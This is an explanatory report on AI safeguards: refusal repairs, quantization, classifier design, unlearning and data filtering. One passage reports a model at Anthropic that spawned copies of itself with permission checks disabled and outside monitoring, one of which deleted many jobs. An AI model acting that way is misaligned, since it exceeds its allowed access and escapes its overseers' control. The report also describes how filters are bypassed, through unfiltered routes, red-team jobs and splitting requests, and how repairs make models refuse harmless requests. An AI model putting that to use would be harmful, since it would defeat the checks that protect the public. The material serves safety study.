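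Yong and Bach retrained one of their models with safety examples mixed into the reasoning data. As few as 50 examples brought its refusal rate above 95%, with no loss on maths and science tests. In about 37% of its safe answers, the model refused even though its reasoning contained an excuse for complying.

Li, Si and colleagues, whose work on hidden refusals appears in the previous section, compared three repairs for models already trained to reason. SafeChain trains a model on about 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with safe step-by-step reasoning. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal activity when a request is harmful. The team's own method, SafeReAct, trains the model so that this activity resembles what it would be with the reasoning neurons switched off. The table gives the results for the Llama and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

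| Repair | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, maths score | Qwen, harmful answers | Qwen, maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 88% | 45% | 92% |
| SafeChain | 27% | 63% | 8% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 2% | 85% | 47% | 92% |
| SafeReAct | 0% | 87% | 1% | 91% |

SafeChain lowered both models' maths scores by more than 20 points and made Llama only slightly safer. Circuit breaking worked well on Llama but not at all on Qwen, so success on one model is weak evidence that a repair will work on another. SafeReAct did best on both, although Li, Si and colleagues again tuned part of their method on requests they also used to test it.

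The same problem occurred outside reasoning, and a similar repair reduced it. A medical version of Llama gave harmful answers to 66% of requests before SafeReAct and 6% after, and a financial version's rate fell from 47% to 3%. The medical version's score on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%.

Repairs can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests, a problem that maths and exam scores don't measure. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two repairs on the same Qwen reasoning model. Both made it refuse every plainly harmful request in the test, but they also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41.2% with one and 36.4% with the other. One of the repairs used STAR-1, the dataset from which Yong and Bach drew their 50 examples. The amount and timing of the safety training might explain why their model kept its maths and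 science scores, but those scores don't show whether it also began refusing ordinary questions. SafeReAct seems to avoid this problem, since it raised refusals of harmless requests by no more than two percentage points in the models that Li, Si and colleagues checked.

### Compressing a model

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer digits, without training on new examples, so that the model needs less memory and is less expensive to run. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so compressing a model from 16 bits to 4 rounds nearly every weight. Engineers choose the rounding to keep the model's ordinary answers as good as possible, and they often check the result by testing the quality of those answers.

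Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether such a check also protects refusals. The study covered 51 versions of six small models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. In ten versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop in refusals was in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, whose main quality score rose by 8 points. All ten cases remained after a second AI judge relabelled more than 11,000 answers.

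The compression method mattered as much as the number of bits. Seven of the ten cases were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, which are popular 4-bit methods. A third format, which also uses about 4 bits, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 3 points, though one of its six versions failed Kadadekar's overall safety checks. A 5-bit version of that format stayed within 3 points and had no failures. At around 2 bits, the refusal rate changed by as much as 16 points.

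Kadadekar couldn't find a simple internal cause for the lost refusals. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests picked up 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true of the compressed models in general and didn't identify the dangerous ones. The internal direction for refusal was almost unchanged in every version tested. The clearest signs were in how the answers began. Models that lost refusals used more varied openings, while the originals had relied on a few stock phrases. This agrees with the evidence that refusals depend on a narrow set of opening words, but it is only a correlation. The study also provides little evidence about large models, which might tolerate rounding better or worse.

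Compression can weaken a model's refusals, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it can also strengthen them by accident. The paper cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. Engineers therefore can't predict the effect from the level of compression alone and have to test each compressed version.

Refusals can also disappear when a developer compresses the input without changing the weights. Some systems use a separate encoder to turn a long text into a shorter internal form before the main model reads it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) attributes the resulting loss of refusals to the fact that developers train these encoders to preserve meaning. The main model, however, learned to refuse in response to particular patterns in its input, and a compressed request can keep its full meaning but lose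 those patterns.

Researchers have tried repairing models with compressed weights both after and during compression. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested four kinds of quantization and introduced a patch that restores refusals in an already compressed model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this patch needs extra curated data and gives up some of the savings from compression. It proposes making safety one of the goals of the compression itself. *Q-realign* (2026) uses compression to restore refusals that a model has already lost. Its method pushes the model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests further apart while it rounds the weights. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with accuracy, which depends on keeping those responses close to what they were.

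## How do filters and classifiers around a model fail?

Fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its refusals, but it doesn't affect a classifier that runs as a separate program. Such a classifier may still score a harmful request as harmless, or a setting elsewhere in the developer's software may keep the request from reaching it. Developers put a lot of work into measuring how often classifiers misclassify text, but those tests don't detect text that never reaches the classifier. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, for example, did not run on about 133 million exchanges over eleven months.

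### From a score to a block

A classifier works much like an email spam filter. Anthropic uses that comparison for a classifier it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to identify conversations about nuclear weapons. A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, and the software blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activity instead of the text:

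score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The *a*s are the activity levels inside the model at the current token, and the *w*s and *b* are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples. As before, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of −3 gives a score of 0.05, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives 0.95. Other classifiers are small language models, but they also produce a score that the software compares with a threshold. Because a probe depends on the activity of one particular model, retraining or compressing that model could make the probe less accurate.

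Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. With a threshold of 0.9, a classifier might catch 7 of them and block 20 harmless requests. At 0.5 it might catch 9 and block 200, and at 0.1 it might catch all 10 and block 3,000. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. Catching the last harmful request means blocking another 2,800 harmless ones. Even at 0.5, where the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.2% of harmless requests, 200 of the 209 blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare.

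Tests with a different mix of requests can hide this. Anthropic tried the nuclear classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts, and it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones without flagging any harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were 400 prompts, only about 110 were harmless, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 2%. When Anthropic ran the classifier on some of its live traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

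### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to make its filters use less compute and harder to bypass. The filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules defining harmful and acceptable content, which the researchers use to generate training examples.

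The older design had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. A request and an answer can each look harmless but be harmful together, and attackers used this to get past both classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then, as the model writes the answer, checks it in batches together with the request. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

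To save compute, a two-stage system screens every exchange with a lightweight classifier and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more compute but doesn't affect the user, so the first stage can have a low threshold for flagging exchanges. However, the stronger classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the first one misses.

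The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage. The main model has already produced the activity that the probe reads, so the probe adds almost no cost. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two results:

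final score = 0.55 × probe's raw score + 0.45 × classifier's raw score

A raw score is the input to σ. Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted bypasses agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers.

Training the probe was tricky, because each training label covers a whole conversation while the probe has to score every token as it appears. Two answers might share a harmless opening before one of them turns to weapons. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a score of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a block, and then weighted the error at each position:

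weight at position t = exp(averaged score at t) ÷ sum of exp(averaged score) over all positions

Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty when the answer later turns harmful. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier bypass attempts, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe, and more often against versions trained without the averaging or the weighting. These saved attempts were fixed, whereas a real attacker would adapt them to the new probe.

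The researchers therefore also asked people to attack the complete systems. Testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

| System | Running cost (older design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live requests refused |
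|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got the final version to give answers of that quality to all eight questions. The final version also used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

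The evidence that the final version is cheaper to run is stronger than the evidence that it protects better. If it were as easy to break as the older design, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal methods for breaking the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

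Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for a system that Anthropic researchers described in 2025. Their own version of the older design had a rate of 0.073%, so most of that improvement can't come from the new architecture. The final version refused slightly more than the two versions before it. It uses much less compute for roughly the same number of false alarms.

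For most of these comparisons, the researchers set the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations that they used to represent harmless use. At that threshold, better classifiers caught a larger share of harmful requests.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms with Fable 5. When it brought the model back after the suspension, Anthropic said it trains the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request.

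| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
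| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

High-risk dual use is the hardest category for a classifier to handle. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, may type exactly what a criminal would. The difference is who they are and whether they have permission. The text may not show either, so more training data can't fully solve the problem.

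Some of the boundaries also depend on what other AI models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find software flaws that other widely available models could find, since this mostly helps defenders, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. As competing models improve, the classifiers may need to allow requests that they should block today.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so that a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is will still be blocked.

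Fallback gives Anthropic more freedom to set a cautious threshold, because users accept false alarms more easily when they still get an answer from a capable model instead of a refusal. Anthropic said only that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions during the launch period. That limit is 100 times the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the two systems cover different topics.

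The margin makes bypasses harder but can't rule them out. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal bypass, a single method that works across many harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic wrote at the time that preventing every universal bypass was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone could use them widely. The public release went ahead on that basis, and a bypass of Fable 5 followed in June 2026.

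According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay it for weeks or months. By August, Anthropic had added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly go to Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

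Raising the threshold would also have reduced the fallbacks, but it would have let more harmful requests through. A retrained classifier can avoid that if it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give catch rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can see how much more convenient Fable 5 has become but not whether the change weakened protection.

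The fallback model for blocked biology requests has also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. This needs to be checked again each time the fallback model is upgraded.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a failure that no choice of threshold could have prevented. Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. The Next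 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure in detail.

The cause was a flag (a setting that tells the software how to treat a piece of traffic) that Anthropic intended for internal use only. On the feedback platforms, it turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. In Anthropic's words, such traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone watching for alerts would have seen none, whether or not anyone had asked a harmful question. To find the problem, someone had to read the raw conversations or audit which traffic the classifiers were running on.

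Outside vendors had hired and vetted the workers. Many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable malicious actors that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to get harmful answers out of a model.

A single flag therefore disabled much of what should have been a layered defence. Anthropic had listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls as separate parts of its safeguards plan. On the feedback platforms, access control depended on whom the vendors hired, and the flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and removed the alerts that monitoring would have used, leaving only the models' own refusals unaffected.

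Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic found the gap. The company received an outside tip about a different problem on the same platforms in April 2026, the month the gap ended. Investigating one problem may have uncovered the other, but neither account connects them.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

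The review suggests that widespread, open misuse is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against misuse by a careful attacker. According to Anthropic, a red-teaming job would have been a good way for an attacker to get access, and requests for dangerous material would have looked like ordinary work in that job. Staff read fewer than one in ten of the flagged red-teaming conversations, and finding nothing in 30 conversations doesn't rule out a problem in one in 20 of the others. The review also depended on Sonnet 5, which may have missed some conversations, as any classifier does.

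Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the company believes that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,660 each, so many workers could have come back many times. Someone who splits a project into harmless-looking pieces would probably also have short conversations.

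The discovery led Anthropic to correct its previous risk report, which it published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. That report hadn't treated the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic has raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues" that it doesn't know about, and it hopes the disclosure will prompt other developers to check their own systems. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that when people say they got past a classifier, there is a good chance they found a route where it wasn't running.

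### Why coverage can matter more than accuracy

A simple formula shows how gaps and misses combine:

harmful requests that get through = total × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

Coverage is the share of harmful requests that reach a working filter, and the catch rate is the share of those that the filter blocks. Suppose coverage is 98% and the catch rate is 95%. Out of 100 harmful requests, two never reach the filter and it misses about five of the other 98, so about seven get through. If engineers raise the catch rate to 99%, the filter misses only about one, and about three get through.

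Now suppose that a new product launches without the filter and coverage falls to 90%. Of every 100 requests, ten never reach the improved classifier, so even a perfect classifier would not stop them. The improved classifier misses about one of the other 90, so about 11 get through in total. The system now performs worse than it did with the old classifier, although every test of the classifier itself shows an improvement.

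The example is optimistic because it assumes harmful requests are spread evenly across all traffic. People who want harmful answers look for routes without a filter and may share them. If the filter covers 98% of all traffic but 30 of 100 harmful requests arrive through the other 2%, about 31 get through, even if the filter catches 99% of the harmful requests it checks. A developer who reports coverage as a share of all traffic can therefore badly overestimate the protection.

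The model may still refuse requests that get past the filter. If it refuses nine in ten, the 11 requests in the second case lead to about one harmful answer. This estimate holds only if the two safeguards fail independently, but people who can get around a filter may also be better than average at wording a request so that the model answers it.

### Other configuration faults

The outside tip in April 2026 concerned a few contractors at data-labelling vendors. According to The Next Web, they had used a flaw in a feedback platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software connect directly to a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors didn't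 reach the model's weights or any customer data. They deliberately bypassed an access rule to get the key, but the missing classifiers were an existing coverage gap. The stolen key would have exposed less if the classifiers had been running on that route.

A shorter fault weakened Fable 5's protection against distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs in bulk to train another model. A distilled model could gain some of Fable 5's abilities but none of its safeguards. To make the outputs less useful for distillation, Anthropic has a smaller model shorten and reword much of the text Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. According to ai.rud.is, a bug made this rewording less effective on one of the company's products for a few days after launch. Fixing the bug protects later outputs, but Anthropic can't take back any that were collected during those days.

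In another failure inside Anthropic, an employee whose AI use wasn't covered by logging or automated monitoring gave a model an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the model to start more copies of itself with their permission checks turned off, also outside monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The deletions revealed the problem. Anthropic believes the copy meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the copies from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

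Filters on training data can also fail unnoticed. Claude Opus 4 had accidentally learned from transcripts of one of Anthropic's published experiments, so the company set up filters to keep them out of later training data. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that the filters "had not filtered transcripts for several model generations without anyone noticing", because someone had configured them wrongly. Copies of the transcripts on other websites also lacked the marker that identified them as material to exclude. Anthropic discovered the problem only while investigating a recent model's behaviour, and it now suspects that all its released models with knowledge from after December 2024 trained on at least some of the transcripts. Turning a classifier back on can protect users immediately, even after months, but repairing a data filter doesn't change the models that have already learned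 from what it let through.

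## Can a dangerous capability be removed for good?

The two main ways to remove a dangerous capability, so that a safeguard failure can't expose it, are unlearning, which is applied to a finished model, and filtering the training data. So far, unlearning has mostly hidden knowledge that later training brings back. Filtering can keep knowledge of a specialised subject out of a model through a lot of further training, but it probably can't keep out hacking skills, because so much of hacking draws on ordinary programming.

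### What unlearning trains a model to do

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model on a forget set, which contains the knowledge developers want gone, and a retain set of ordinary text. They minimise

training loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still predicts the dangerous text well. The retain loss is high if the model has become worse at ordinary text, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the forget loss is ln(p), the usual training loss with its sign reversed, so each step lowers p, the probability of the correct next token. This process has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, ran gradient ascent without a retain loss on models that had learned a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The models'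 scores fell to zero on both the text they were supposed to forget and the material they were supposed to keep.

A gentler method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains a model to change its internal activity at one chosen layer. It pushes the activity caused by dangerous text towards a fixed random direction and keeps the activity caused by ordinary text close to what it was before. The later layers then receive something like noise whenever the dangerous topic comes up.

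A model can satisfy either objective without losing the knowledge. If training scrambles the signal that retrieves a fact about a virus, the loss can fall as far as it would if the fact were erased. The retain loss favours this outcome, because dangerous and harmless knowledge share weights and a small edit disturbs less of what the developer wants to keep. Developers use low learning rates for the same reason. According to Zhang and colleagues, three popular unlearning benchmarks use peak rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama-3-8B was trained at up to 0.0003.

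Ordinary tests can't distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. The standard test for biology, WMDP-Bio, is a multiple-choice quiz about facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so a model would score about 25% whether it knew nothing or had all the knowledge but couldn't access it.

### How much knowledge came back

The early results were discouraging. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, cite two studies first released in 2024, by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues, as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly recover an unlearned capability. A third study from that year, by Doshi and Stickland, found that the examples don't have to be about the unlearned subject. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited several studies in which fewer than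 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

Newer methods have the same weakness. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied nine unlearning methods to three recent open-weight models. They then fine-tuned the results on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, after taking out the life-science material. On a Qwen3.5 model, RMU did best of the methods that left the model usable, lowering its WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 44.1%. After the fine-tuning, the score was back at 78.3%. Jin and colleagues measure durability as

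kept share = (original score − score after fine-tuning) ÷ (original score − score after unlearning)

For this model, only about an eighth of the removal was left (4.9 ÷ 39.1), even though nobody had tried to bring the knowledge back. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the model's weights, because it is hard to see how else it could gain 34 points in biology from text with the biology taken out.

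### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization can bring knowledge back without any training at all. It rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

stored weight = step × round(weight ÷ step), where step = largest weight in the group ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1.6. With 4 bits, the step between rounded values is 1.6 ÷ 8 = 0.2. If unlearning shifted a weight from 0.52 to 0.55, both values round to 0.6 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 1.6 ÷ 128 = 0.0125. The old value rounds to 0.525 and the new one stays at 0.55, so the edit survives.

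When weights are rounded to steps of 0.2, a shift of 0.03 takes about 15% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those weights moves by a full step. The other 85% of the edits are lost in rounding, and that share grows as the edits get smaller. Unlearning that aims to leave the rest of the model undisturbed makes small edits, so it is especially likely to lose them.

Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with a retain loss kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Unlearning lowered one of the Harry Potter models' scores for continuing passages word for word from 99.8 out of 100 to 13.0. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 75.6, not far below the 85.3 the original model scored after the same rounding. Rounding to 8 bits left the score at 12.4. On the news articles, the more elaborate 4-bit methods AWQ and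 GPTQ, which can also weaken refusals, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

As a control, the study tested a model that had never trained on the forget set. It scored 14.3 on the same passages and 13.6 after 4-bit rounding, so rounding restored knowledge only when the model had once learned it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the edits large enough to survive rounding by raising the learning rate for the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. With one unlearning method, the word-for-word score stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding, but the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Another method caused much less damage, though the model still lost some of the related knowledge it was meant to keep. These experiments concern copied books and news rather than weapons, but rounding affects small edits the same way whatever the subject.

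### Leaving the knowledge out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered biology out of the data for some of them. A program searched every document for a long list of technical terms. In the strictest version, it discarded any document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

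O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability outside biology on tests of school and university subjects, common sense and reading. Biology knowledge was harder to measure, because always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

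The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers of the kind the filter was built to catch. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method applied to finished models.

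Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, and they expect good data to be the real obstacle. The papers they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and material about actual weapons could be harder to assemble. Their models were also weak by the standards of the time. They stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and a stronger model might work out more of the missing biology from what the filter leaves in.

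The team also tried replacing the missing biology with false biology written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They expected this to make relearning even harder. It brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong text about biology taught the models enough to guess better.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

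A model that lacks certain facts can still use them if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. But the researchers note that the user could then also have found it without the model, so the model may not add much.

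Circuit breaking helped here. Models with both protections usually couldn't use the abstract even when it was supplied. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, all of the defences failed.

This limit could be convenient for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous papers and give vetted researchers a version that can look them up in a database. The capability would then depend on who can reach the database, and that access rule can fail in the same ways as any other.

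### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is crude. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier had a precision of only 44% when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A filter can also miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document. In a similar way, the language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from quotations in a few of its English training documents.

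In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities. In the stricter of two versions, they replaced every medical token with a blank marker and never trained the model to predict the marker.

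The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With whole-document filtering, the factor was about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly, but scores in other subjects didn't drop. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, although the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

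The results on relearning are more mixed. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. This took 13 times fewer tokens after RMU than after the stricter token filtering, but only 1.5 times fewer than after document filtering. Document filtering therefore appears only slightly more durable than unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold difference. The studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and definitions of recovery. Medicine also appears in far more everyday writing than virology does, so a document filter may miss more of it.

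Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can learn to refuse questions about the subject missing from their training data. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with the stricter token filtering refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also worse at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse the whole missing subject, but not selected parts of it.

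### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Another approach lets a model learn from dangerous text, but only in weights that the developer can remove afterwards. Shilov and colleagues reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology in a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. The researchers turned those weights off during training on articles clearly about other subjects, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

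Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to its normal level took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

The main attraction of reserving weights for a subject is that the method tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved weights have become good at biology, training on unlabelled biology articles tends to update them too. Roland and colleagues tested this with a related design, which gives a model a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They left half the training data unlabelled. After ordinary filtering, the model was as good at the subjects it should have lacked as a normal model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% when the modules were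 removed instead. The researchers tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect a larger effort to bring back part of a capability even after data filtering.

Roland and colleagues want developers to switch these modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else, so that one model can serve both groups. But switching a module back on fully restores its capability, so a wrong setting could expose that capability to the public, much as a single flag switched off Anthropic's biology classifiers. The capability is gone only from copies of the model that don't contain the module.

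Both designs have to be in place from the start of pretraining. Jin and colleagues developed a version for finished mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer and trained the model to send text about biology or hacking mainly to the new ones. Removing the new experts left the Qwen3.5 model with a WMDP-Bio score of 62.9%, where chance is 25%, so much of the knowledge had stayed in the rest of the model. A light round of RMU lowered the score to 32.4%. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the three models.

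| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| Experts removed, plus light RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Same, but fine-tuned with the experts attached and cut afterwards | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Same, but fine-tuned after the experts were gone | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

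Jin and colleagues emphasise the fifth row, where the extra experts absorb most of the biology that returns during fine-tuning, and removing them removes it too. Only the developer can do this. Anyone who downloads the released model has to fine-tune it without those experts, so the last row better shows what would happen after release. By the formula above, between 35% and 51% of the removal survives there. That is better than RMU alone on all three models but far from permanent, even though the fine-tuning data contained nothing meant to restore the knowledge.

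The method also damages some harmless knowledge. The Qwen3.5 model's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, while RMU alone left it unchanged. Across the three models, 57% to 75% of the loss came from biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of the questions.

### Does filtering work better for complex skills?

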